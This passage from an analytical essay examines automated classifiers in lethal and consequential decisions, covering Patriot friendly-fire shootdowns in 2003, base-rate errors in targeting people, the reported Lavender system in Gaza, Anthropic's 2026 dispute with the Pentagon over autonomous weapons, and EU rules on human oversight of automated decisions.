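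Automatic missile-defence weapons generally follow simple hand-written rules rather than a learned classifier. They are a precedent for letting a classifier fire by itself, because they show how armed forces limit an automatic weapon and how those limits fail, but they can't tell us how often a learned classifier would make mistakes.

### Patriot's automatic mode

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) explains that engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had by then worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years.

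Patriot operates much lower, where many aircraft fly and targets are easier to misidentify. This is a distribution shift, though nobody had trained the system on data. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use the automatic mode. But ballistic missiles are too fast for an operator to direct every step of an interception, so crews used the automatic mode against Scuds in 1991. The Army came to rely on it. Hawley warned against this reliance in an unpublished 1992 paper, but the Army reduced its crews' training and experience.

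### The British Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. on 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Royal Air Force Tornado began its descent towards an air base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile (a type that homes in on radar) flying straight at the battery. The battery fired a missile that killed the pilot and the navigator.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry. The computer recognised hostile missiles by their flight path and other features, including failure to answer an electronic "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal. Its criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and the descending Tornado met them. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known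 threat from Iraq. The investigators could see this fault because people had written the criteria down, but they could not have read a learned classifier's rule in the same way.

Two kinds of identification failed. The Tornado did not answer the encrypted IFF signal, probably because a power supply had failed without triggering a cockpit warning. All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted signal, but the battery did not have the codes for it. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

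The inquiry calls the battery's operation "autonomous", meaning that the crew had no direct link to headquarters. It describes the crew launching the missile, while Hawley's account implies that Patriot units were in automatic mode. In either case, the crew had about a minute to decide and accepted the computer's classification. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. US Central Command's investigation found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed the rules, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

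### The American F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, commanders had Patriot units keep their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready, which gave commanders a chance to check the target again.

On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were near Karbala in central Iraq, returning to their aircraft carrier. Two Patriot batteries and their command centre all reported an incoming Iraqi missile. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes Central Command's finding that the matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident". According to Hawley, there was no missile, and radar interference had produced a false track.

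The officer directing the engagement ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the order triggered a launch. In the last stage of its flight, the interceptor used its own seeker and homed in on one of the F/A-18s instead of a ballistic missile. It killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

The Washington Post reports instead that the command centre ordered the launch. NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a copy of an NBC News report, quotes the investigation's finding that the centre ordered a battery "to launch status" and violated the proper procedures in doing so. That wording fits Hawley's version better.

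Neither Hawley nor The Washington Post mentions whether the F/A-18 answered an IFF signal. If Hawley is right, an answer might not have saved White, because the batteries were tracking a nonexistent missile and the interceptor found the aircraft only after launch.

The second battery's report may have been weak confirmation of the first. Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggests in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft* that two similar radars tracking the same aircraft can create a false missile target. If his guess is correct, the error came from the two radars operating together, and their agreement was not evidence of a real missile.

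### Two errors in 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, judged Patriot's missile defence in the war "a substantial success". Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused damage or deaths. During the same month, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

Patriot shot down one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 flights, an error rate of about 0.005%. But US units engaged only 11 targets, and two of them (18%) were friendly. This is the same base-rate effect as in the bank's fraud filter. By the rule of three, testers would need about 61,500 flights without an error to show that the rate was below one in 20,500, which is more than the coalition made.

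Nobody knows how many people the nine missiles would have killed. One hit like the one in 1991 would have killed far more people than the three Patriot killed by mistake, so using Patriot was probably better than having no defence. That does not justify the way the Army used it, because a more carefully controlled Patriot might have stopped the same missiles without killing the airmen.

### Automation bias and the limits of watching

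Automation bias, or trusting a machine's output too readily, helps explain why the operators accepted both classifications. Patriot's organisational culture encouraged this bias by emphasising quick reactions and unquestioning trust in the system, as Hawley (2007) explains in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*. Training consisted largely of rote drills. Tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify targets, but the crews' training did not include this information.

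Ding traces the problem to how the Army bought the software. The contractor left most feedback and evaluation until the system was nearly complete, when it was too late to change the basic design.

Long quiet periods also make supervision harder. A general who asked Hawley's laboratory for help described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The ICRC adds that an operator may shift moral responsibility to the machine, an effect it calls a "moral buffer".

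The crew that shot down the Tornado had two of the three things a supervisor needs, time and a means of intervening, since they could have held their fire. They lacked awareness, because they had no wider picture of the airspace. In the second case, the officer could have left the launchers on standby but did not know, or had forgotten, that the batteries were in automatic mode. An operator can abort a Patriot missile in flight, but Navy officials told White's father that his son had less than ten seconds between seeing the launch and being hit. An Army board still recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the engagement, a recommendation Hawley attributes to hindsight bias. Central Command decided against disciplinary action.

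The ICRC suggests designing weapons so that the operator always receives an alert and has enough time to intervene before the weapon fires. That would suit slow targets, but some ballistic missiles leave too little time.

People can also misjudge a situation that the machine has reported correctly. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Ding explains that the ship's computer system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, while the crew reported that it was descending towards them as an attacker would. The display did not show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, so operators had to work it out by comparing readings during a battle. An engineer had argued for such an indicator in the 1970s.

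Friendly fire has continued in recent years:

- In December 2024 the US cruiser Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 after identifying it as a Houthi cruise missile, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Both crew members ejected safely. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes a radio call of "Stop shooting at us", after which word of a possible mistake spread for minutes but nobody gave an order.
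- In March 2026 a Kuwaiti fighter was the suspected cause of the loss of three American F-15s, whose six crew members all survived, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*.
- On 4 December 2026 "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft brought down an F-16, whose pilot ejected, as Phillips (2026) reports in *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft*.

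These cases show that banning automatic fire would not end friendly fire, but not whether people or automatic systems make more mistakes per target.

### Which controls would have prevented the deaths

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report by SIPRI and the ICRC, recommends combining three kinds of control. Controls on the weapon limit its targets, task, effects, and duration and area of operation, and include ways to switch it off. Controls on the environment keep the weapon and civilians apart. Controls through human–machine interaction let a person supervise the weapon and intervene. The table applies all three to the 2003 deaths.

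| Kind of control | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon and targets | Probably: criteria based on Iraq's own missiles might well have excluded the Tornado | Unlikely: shooting at ballistic missiles was Patriot's main task, and the false track looked like one |
| Environment | Possibly: a return route that avoided the Patriot batteries | Possibly, though the battery was protecting troops whom aircraft might need to support |
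| Human supervision | Probably: a full link to headquarters, or a crew trained to look for false alarms | Probably, if readying a launcher had not also fired it; less surely if the operators had still had to approve the shot |

Limits on targets work only if the classifier can recognise the targets it must not attack. Patriot was there to stop ballistic missiles and could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, but it had no assigned role against aircraft. In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, Postol argues that it had no reason to fire at any aircraft, because Iraq's air force was grounded. But Patriot shot down both aircraft because it had classified them, or a false track near them, as missiles.

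Keeping civilians away would not have helped either, since all three victims were coalition aircrew. The Defense Science Board recommended creating safe return corridors for aircraft and repairing the encrypted IFF system, which had also performed poorly in exercises. The repair does not fully fit any of the three kinds of control, because it gives the classifier better information instead of restricting it. The RAF inquiry was most confident in this remedy, concluding that a reply to the encrypted signal would have prevented the attack on the Tornado.

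The most common recommendation was more supervision. An Army briefing in July 2003 advised crews to operate Patriot manually, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The Defense Science Board also wanted operators to have more control. The Army later added checks on firing decisions and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

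The strictest form of supervision could leave too little time to fire. After White's death, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for anyone to obtain that permission, so the rule in effect took Patriot out of the war. No more ballistic missiles came after the rule was imposed.

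## Telling combatants from civilians

Combatants are harder to identify than ballistic missiles, which radar can distinguish from airliners by their speed and flight path. No sensor can measure whether a person is a combatant, because that depends on which group the person belongs to, what they are doing and why. The law of armed conflict still requires attackers to make this judgment. Under the rule of distinction, they may direct attacks only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives such as tanks or ammunition stores.

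### What the rule asks of an attacker

Recognising an object may not be enough to show that it is a lawful target. Trabucco and Heller's *Beyond the Ban* gives the example of a civilian truck loaded with building supplies and parked where enemy forces operate. To spare it, an attacker has to recognise that it is a vehicle rather than a gun emplacement, a truck rather than a tank, civilian rather than military, and loaded with building supplies rather than ammunition. An attacker who got each step right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get all four right about 81% of the time. If a tarpaulin covers the load, a camera may be unable to show what the truck is carrying.

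A person's status can also change within minutes. Soldiers are lawful targets even while asleep, but not once they have clearly shown that they want to surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. A white flag is fairly easy to recognise, but an unconscious soldier gives no signal, and a soldier lying still behind a wall may be dying or taking aim.

Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under the ICRC's 2009 guidance, trucking ammunition to a gun crew in action counts as direct participation, but trucking it from a factory to a port does not, although the two look alike from the air.

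Attackers may also target members of an armed group at any time if their continuing role is to fight. The ICRC excludes people who only recruit or raise money for the group, while some states, including the United States, define membership more broadly. Developers would have to choose between these views before labeling their training data.

If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the attacker to treat them as one. The Protocol does not specify how much doubt triggers this rule. A classifier needs a threshold, so whoever sets it decides how much doubt to accept.

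### Two combatants in every hundred people

Suppose a classifier labels 100,000 people, 2% of whom are combatants, and labels 95% of each group correctly. These figures are illustrative.

| | Combatants | Civilians | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged as combatants | 1,900 | 4,900 | 6,800 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 93,100 | 93,200 |

Only about 28% of the people flagged are combatants. A force that attacked everyone flagged would strike more than two civilians for every combatant, even though the classifier is "95% accurate". For 90% of those flagged to be combatants, the classifier could wrongly flag at most about one civilian in 460.

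A base rate of 2% is realistic for the war in Gaza. Middle East Eye describes an Israeli intelligence database that listed 47,653 people as active members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, about 2% of Gaza's 2.3 million people.

The base rate depends on where the classifier is used. If half the people it observes are combatants, as might be true around a defended trench, and its error rates stay the same, 95% of the people it flags will be combatants. Restricting the area can therefore help more than considerably improving the classifier.

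A second check also helps if its errors are independent of the first check's. An equally accurate one would raise the share of combatants among those flagged from 28% to 88%. But a reviewer who looks at the same phone records and pictures is likely to make some of the same mistakes.

### Public evidence from real systems

Most published performance figures measure how well classifiers recognise objects. Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, uses classifiers to find things of military interest in images from drones and other sources. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, whose accuracy fell to less than 30% in snow. Image recognition has improved since then, so these figures are mainly of historical interest. They also don't measure how well a classifier can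 tell whether a person is a lawful target.

Trabucco and Heller cite a security scanner that can identify the type of weapon someone is carrying through a doorway with nearly 95% accuracy. Identifying weapons isn't enough to tell combatants from civilians, because police officers and shopkeepers may carry guns in a war zone and a fighter may be unarmed.

In Ukraine, both sides have used drones that can attack without further human help. Trabucco and Heller mention Russia's Lancet and Ukraine's Punisher, though people normally supervised both. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. That is a large military advantage, especially when jamming cuts the link to the operator, but the hit rate doesn't measure whether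 the targets were lawful.

Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the US military confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the 2026 war with Iran and said that people made the final decisions. Haaretz reported in 2026, based on internal Israeli army documents, that software on board Israeli drones detected and classified targets over Gaza and Lebanon, and that drones with this software later flew over Iran. None of these accounts gives the rate at which the software mistook civilians for combatants, which is the most important figure for distinction.

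### Lavender

The most detailed public account of a classifier that selects people is *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), which draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had been involved in using AI to find targets. They described a program called Lavender that scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak it marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants, most of them junior.

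Human Rights Watch (2024) believes that Lavender, or a tool built on the same technology, uses "positive unlabeled learning". Developers give the algorithm examples of known militants and a much larger group of people whose status is unconfirmed, and it looks for people in the second group who resemble the known militants. A book by the head of the Israeli intelligence unit 8200 lists clues that such a program might use, including being in a chat group with a known militant and frequently changing phone or address, though families who have fled bombing may also change both.

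The training examples may have been wrong too. One of Abraham's sources said they included civil defence workers and other employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom the source did not consider militants. A program trained on such examples will flag similar people. Epic's sepsis model had a similar fault, because it had learned to match billing codes.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked. They judged that 90% were affiliated with Hamas, and the army then approved sweeping use of the list, according to Abraham's sources.

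The reported 10% error rate is the share of marked people who should not have been on the list. The chance that Lavender would mark a given civilian would be much lower. If 10% of the 37,000 people marked were marked wrongly, Lavender marked 3,700 people by mistake, or about one in 600 of the Gazans who were not militants. That rate would be far better than the rate for the classifier in the illustrative example, but Lavender would still have put thousands of the wrong people on a list of bombing targets.

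Even the 10% figure is uncertain. If the sample contained 300 people, sampling error alone gives a range of about 7% to 14%, or roughly 2,600 to 5,200 people. The threshold also changed after the check. A senior officer Abraham calls B. said the army attacked people with lower scores on days when it didn't have enough targets. Those people were presumably more likely to be civilians, so the error rate measured at the higher threshold would be too low for them.

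The army denies the central claim. In a statement reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed militants it may attack. The army says it uses no AI system to identify militants or predict who is one, and that analysts must independently verify every target.

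RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that outsiders cannot fully check the reports without access to the army's systems. The two accounts of human review could both be partly true, since the army describes what its rules require and the officers describe what they did. The army's denial that any software predicts who is a militant is harder to accept. Abraham obtained a recording of a 2023 lecture in which an Israeli officer described a tool that ranked people by their similarity to known militants, with a threshold for treating them as targets. The officer also stressed that people make the final decisions.

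Refusenik's *Israeli Whistleblowers Expose the Machinery of Algorithmic Slaughter* (2026) reports that 24 Israeli intelligence personnel describe automated targeting in the documentary *NAZA*. Testimony can show how people used a system, but measuring its error rate would require the army's records or an independent check of them.

### Twenty seconds of approval

According to Abraham's sources, the only check the army required before bombing a suspected junior militant's home was that the target was male, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. B. said the check took about 20 seconds per target and that he had "zero added value as a human". A separate step estimated how many bystanders the strike might kill.

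Checking that each flagged person is a man catches some errors. If half of the 4,900 civilians flagged in the illustrative example are women, the check removes those 2,450 women from the list. The other 2,450 are civilian men, who still outnumber the 1,900 combatants. This check protects the civilian men no more than having no approval step would, though the system formally has a human in the loop.

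An officer can still refuse to continue, or notice that commanders have lowered the threshold. The public knows about Lavender only because people who had worked with it talked to a journalist, and a fully automatic system would have fewer potential witnesses.

Nominal approval can also be worse than none if it makes others less careful. Ben Daniel argues in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026) that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. A signature on each target would add to that appearance. Uber made a similar mistake in Tempe when it weakened the car's other safeguards because it had a supervisor in the driver's seat.

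An army could test whether its reviewers catch mistakes. Airport security services insert images of weapons into the X-rays that screeners examine and count how many the screeners notice. Intelligence officers could likewise add the files of known civilians to the reviewers' queue, with no possibility of a strike, and count how many the reviewers reject. A reviewer who checks only the target's sex would approve every civilian man in the test.

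A longer review would have been slow but feasible. Twenty seconds for each of 37,000 people comes to about 206 hours. At an hour each, 100 analysts working 40 hours a week would have needed a little over nine weeks. One officer defended the shorter check to Abraham by saying that junior militants were not worth the time, which is a judgment about priorities, not feasibility.

Better review would not have saved most of the people who died alongside a target. Two of Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks of the war the army allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. If 100 strikes each killed a marked man and three bystanders, and ten of the marked men were not militants, civilians would make up 310 of the 400 dead, or 78%. With a perfect classifier, civilians would still make up 300, or 75%.

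*Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, in +972 Magazine, compares the army's own count of dead militants with the total death toll. The 83% covers the whole campaign, so it is not Lavender's error rate. Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, interviewed in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), argue that Lavender violates the law of armed conflict. The army replies that it assesses each strike individually and does not attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive.

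### Human error and the case for machines

Soldiers also misidentify people, often with no software involved. Trabucco and Heller cite research attributing nearly half of civilian casualties in the war in Afghanistan to misidentification. In one case, American soldiers saw farmers cutting grass in an area where others had attacked US forces. The soldiers mistook metal sickles for guns and assumed the farmers were men because they weren't wearing headscarves. The farmers were women who were using their headscarves to carry the grass. The soldiers killed one of them and injured four others.

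Soldiers don't reliably recognise their own side either. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire destroyed 27 of the 35 American tanks and armoured fighting vehicles lost. Stress, heat and lack of sleep make such mistakes more likely. In one experiment that Trabucco and Heller describe, holding a gun made people more likely to see a gun in someone else's hands.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that machines could do better than human soldiers, for six reasons that Trabucco and Heller summarise. A machine has no instinct to save itself, so it can wait for more information before firing. It may have better sensors, and it feels no fear, hatred or exhaustion. It would probably not keep a first judgement that new evidence contradicts. It can combine information from more sources, faster than a person can. A machine working alongside soldiers could also report any war crimes they commit.

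The first reason is the most persuasive. A soldier who waits to see whether an approaching figure is armed may die, while an army can accept losing a robot. But this helps only if commanders program the robot to wait, and they may not if they are short of robots or in a hurry.

The fourth reason is weaker for learned classifiers, because they acquire expectations from their training data. The Jewish Institute for National Security of America found such a problem in the Gospel, an Israeli program that proposes buildings to attack. The program lacked data on what wasn't a target, because analysts had thrown away the records of cases they rejected.

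People made every decision in the American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021, which killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport. Expecting another attack, operators followed a white Toyota Corolla for about eight hours. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation, and what they took for explosives as he loaded the car were probably water containers. The US Air Force's inspector general blamed confirmation bias and poor communication, and found that a child was visible in the video two minutes before the launch.

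The strike shows that human approval, even after hours of observation, does not reliably protect civilians. It is weaker evidence that a machine would have done better. A classifier set to look for a white Corolla carrying explosives could have made the same mistake. The inspector general recommended having someone challenge the team's assumptions before a strike, which would have helped whether a person or a program had first picked out the car.

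In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the management professor Michael Santoro gives the similar example of a white van that may be carrying explosives or civilians. Santoro argues that last-minute approval is least reliable where the stakes are highest, because operators are rushed and under stress. If operators can use clues such as the van's movements and timing, he argues, developers can in principle build those clues into a model. He therefore thinks commanders should decide in advance how to balance missed threats against harm to civilians. Operators would monitor the whole system for signs of failure rather than approve each shot.

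Critics object that training data can't prepare a machine for battle because every battle is different. Santoro replies that a situation too new for the model would probably be too new for a tired operator as well. But an operator who doesn't understand the situation can hold fire, as the rule of doubt requires. A machine can do the same only if it detects that the situation is unfamiliar, and current detectors miss some unfamiliar situations.

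Santoro's argument is strongest when the operator has "no more information than the system itself possesses". Lavender's reviewers could have had more information. The underlying intelligence existed, but the reported procedure did not require them to read it. Their failure is therefore a reason either to automate the decision or to give reviewers the time and evidence they need.

### Objections to machines that select people

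Nobody has published an error rate that would support the optimists' case. To show that a classifier wrongly flags fewer than one civilian in 10,000, testers would need to test it on about 30,000 civilians in realistic conditions without a single error. They would also need many examples of people surrendering or lying wounded. Exercises can use actors, but frightened people in a real war may behave differently.

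Using the classifier in war may not reveal its errors either. After a bomb destroys a house, it may be impossible to establish whether a man killed there was a militant. If the army assumes he was because its classifier marked him as one, it will find no mistakes.

Trabucco and Heller accept that nobody has systematically compared machines and soldiers, and they propose a way to do it. Researchers would break each legal rule into the mental tasks it requires, measure how well people and machines perform each task now, and estimate how far both could improve. This would be worth doing, and until someone does it, the claim that machines will eventually make fewer mistakes than soldiers is a forecast.

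Enemies will try to deceive the classifier, just as insurgents have posed as civilians to fool human soldiers for centuries. But a trick that fools a classifier will work on every copy until its developers correct it, even if it would fool only some soldiers. Deception can also endanger someone else. A militant who knows that the army is tracking his phone can give it to another man, and B. described men being bombed in their homes after being handed a target's phone.

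If a machine spares everyone who raises a white flag, fighters can fake a surrender to get close to it. If it ignores white flags, it will kill people who are trying to surrender. Trabucco and Heller expect machines to recognise the standard gestures of surrender, and machines probably can, but recognising a gesture does not show whether the person making it is sincere.

A classifier also repeats its errors, as Waymo's cars did with school buses. If it has learned to mistake civil defence workers for militants, it can mark all of them as militants in an afternoon, whereas a soldier who makes the same mistake endangers only the workers he meets.

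Accountability is harder to assess. Santoro argues that military law already distinguishes honest mistakes from negligence and intentional wrongdoing, and that it could apply the same distinctions to engineers, buyers and commanders. That may be right in principle, but responsibility could be divided among so many people that each acted reasonably and nobody is held accountable for the deaths. Leaving the decision to humans does not guarantee accountability either, since the Pentagon punished nobody for the Kabul strike.

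Some opponents would object even to a machine that made fewer mistakes than any soldier. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots holds that letting machines use lethal force is incompatible with human dignity. Human Rights Watch warns of "digital dehumanization", in which reducing people to data points makes it easier to decide to harm them. Trabucco and Heller answer that if machines complied with the law better than soldiers, a ban would mean choosing more deaths just so that people did the killing. An opponent can consistently accept those additional deaths, but should admit that they count against a ban.

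B. told Abraham that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He added, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." The first remark supports Arkin's argument about emotion, and the second supports Human Rights Watch's warning. A machine that feels no hatred may lead to fewer revenge murders and still make it easier for an army to kill many more people.

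### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In early 2026, a disagreement about reliability became a public fight between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War). The department wanted AI companies to allow "all lawful uses" of their models, but Anthropic refused to allow two: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence. But he called today's frontier models "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", and wrote that such weapons could not be relied on to show the judgment of trained troops. Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon improve the models' reliability, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

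The company's view came from its own training and testing of Claude, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Amodei's statement gives no error rate, so readers cannot tell how far the model fell short or what rate would be good enough. This makes the statement weaker evidence, though a developer's warning about its own product carries some weight when the developer loses business by giving it.

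Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, replied that the military was developing procedures to match the degree of autonomy to the risk. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports two of his examples. In one, the United States has 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. In the other, a laser shoots down drones approaching a base where soldiers are asleep.

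These are good arguments for automatic defence, but the reliability objection still applies when the targets are people. In both examples, the weapon fires at an incoming object, and few civilians are likely to be nearby. Michael says Anthropic offered exceptions for the missile and for drone swarms. He rejected this approach because he could not predict every use of AI over the next 20 years. Anthropic disputes parts of his account of the talks.

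The Pentagon also argued that suppliers should not make this decision. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" at a meeting in February, but said that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department, according to an account that the court treats as undisputed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a Pentagon spokesman said the department had no interest in deploying autonomous weapons. If so, Anthropic's restriction would not have prevented anything the department then planned to do, though Michael wanted a partner for autonomous systems in the future.

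After Anthropic refused, the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk and began removing its products. The California court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August 2026, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for its criticism. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation under a different law, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

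The courts ruled on the government's powers and Anthropic's rights, not on whether Claude could safely select targets. As of April 2026, the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using any frontier model inside an autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). However, SecurityWeek reports that Claude was part of classified systems that the military used in the war with Iran. A model that helps analysts choose targets raises the same question as Lavender about how much the analysts check its output.

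### The narrow uses some lawyers accept

The lawyer Marco Sassòli suggests letting a weapon choose its own targets only from categories that are "without question, targetable". Tanks, warships and missile launchers are obvious candidates because they are military by nature and an attacker does not have to judge anyone's intentions. Trabucco and Heller write that this restriction would essentially guarantee compliance with the rule of distinction.

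That claim is too strong. The restriction removes the hardest legal judgments, but the classifier may still mistake a tractor for a tank, as Maven's old figures suggest. A tank's crew may also be climbing out to surrender.

Letting a classifier act without supervision works much better when the weapon can operate only where civilians are absent, and only for a limited time. If an anti-tank weapon in an empty stretch of desert mistakes a burnt-out wreck for a tank, it wastes a missile. The same weapon near a village might destroy a tractor with a family on it. The classifier's error rate could be the same in both places, but its false positives would usually do far less harm in the desert.

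No equally safe category of people exists. Uniforms don't provide one, because the law protects army medics and soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, and they wear uniforms too. The ICRC therefore wants to rule out autonomous weapons that target human beings, while Trabucco and Heller would leave the question open until someone has compared machines with soldiers.

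## How laws and proposals draw the line

Lawmakers and armed forces base requirements for human involvement on factors such as how a decision affects someone, which field it belongs to, or whether a weapon attacks people or objects. None of the main rules on automated decisions and weapons sets a maximum error rate. A classifier may therefore need two people's approval in one place and nobody's in another, even if its error rate is the same in both.

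Canada's directive on automated government decisions comes closest to making reversibility the test. It sorts decisions into four levels, from those with brief, reversible effects to those with permanent, irreversible ones. Software may decide alone at the two lower levels, and a person must make the final decision at the two higher ones. Reversibility plays a less direct role in European law and in the rules for weapons.

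### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 covers decisions about a person that are based "solely on automated processing" and have legal or similarly significant effects on that person. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention.

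Such a decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. The organisation therefore needs a human to review the case only after the decision and only on request, much as with appeals under the Digital Services Act.

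Reversibility affects which decisions count as significant. Under guidance that European privacy regulators finalised in 2018, one factor is whether the effect is prolonged or permanent. A blocked payment that the customer can release by text message would probably not qualify, but a block that leaves the customer without money for days might. Letting customers release payments by text message, which made it worthwhile for the bank's classifier to act alone, could therefore also take its decisions outside Article 22.

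A program does not qualify for an exception just by outperforming a person. Under the guidance, automation may be necessary when there are too many cases for people to handle, such as tens of thousands of applications for one job, but not when a less intrusive method would work as well. The rule for health data is stricter. A European clinic that let a program like IDx-DR clear patients by itself would probably need their explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest, at least if an all-clear counts as a significant decision.

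Under the guidance, a company that has an employee sign every decision avoids Article 22 only if the employee has the authority and competence to change the outcome. The EU's Court of Justice went further on 7 December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the weight of each factor secret. It argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision.

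The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led lenders to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case. The judges reasoned that applicants would lose protection if only the lender's action counted as a decision, because the lender usually cannot explain the score and the agency would not have to.

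The judgment makes it harder to pass off an automatic decision as a human one by having someone sign it, but the Court did not define how strong the score's influence must be. The rate at which a lender follows the score cannot show whether the score or a person made the decision, because a careful clerk would also agree with an excellent program nearly every time. The clerk's response when the program is wrong is better evidence.

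### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Under the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, whether a system needs human oversight depends on its field of use. The Act's list of "high-risk" uses includes hiring, marking exams, credit scoring and assessing asylum applications. It explicitly excludes software for detecting financial fraud, so the bank's filter does not count as high-risk, even if it blocks many honest customers.

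Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Developers must also help them stay aware of automation bias. The organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. In general, nobody has to approve each decision, so it can be enough for a person to monitor the system and intervene when needed.

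The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people without their active involvement, usually from a distance and by their faces. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The second check helps less when both people look at the same blurred picture, because they will often make the same mistake.

EU or national law can waive this check for police, border and asylum authorities if the check would be disproportionate. Mistakes by these authorities can lead to an arrest or a deportation. Separate provisions still bar police from making a decision with adverse legal effects based only on a match, so at least one person has to be involved.

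All three criteria appear in the Act's rules for changing the high-risk list. When the European Commission considers adding a use, it must weigh how easily people can correct or reverse the outcome, how much benefit the system is likely to bring, and whether existing law already offers redress or limits the risk. Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. Once a use is on the list, Article 14 applies even if an organisation can show that its own errors are easy to undo.

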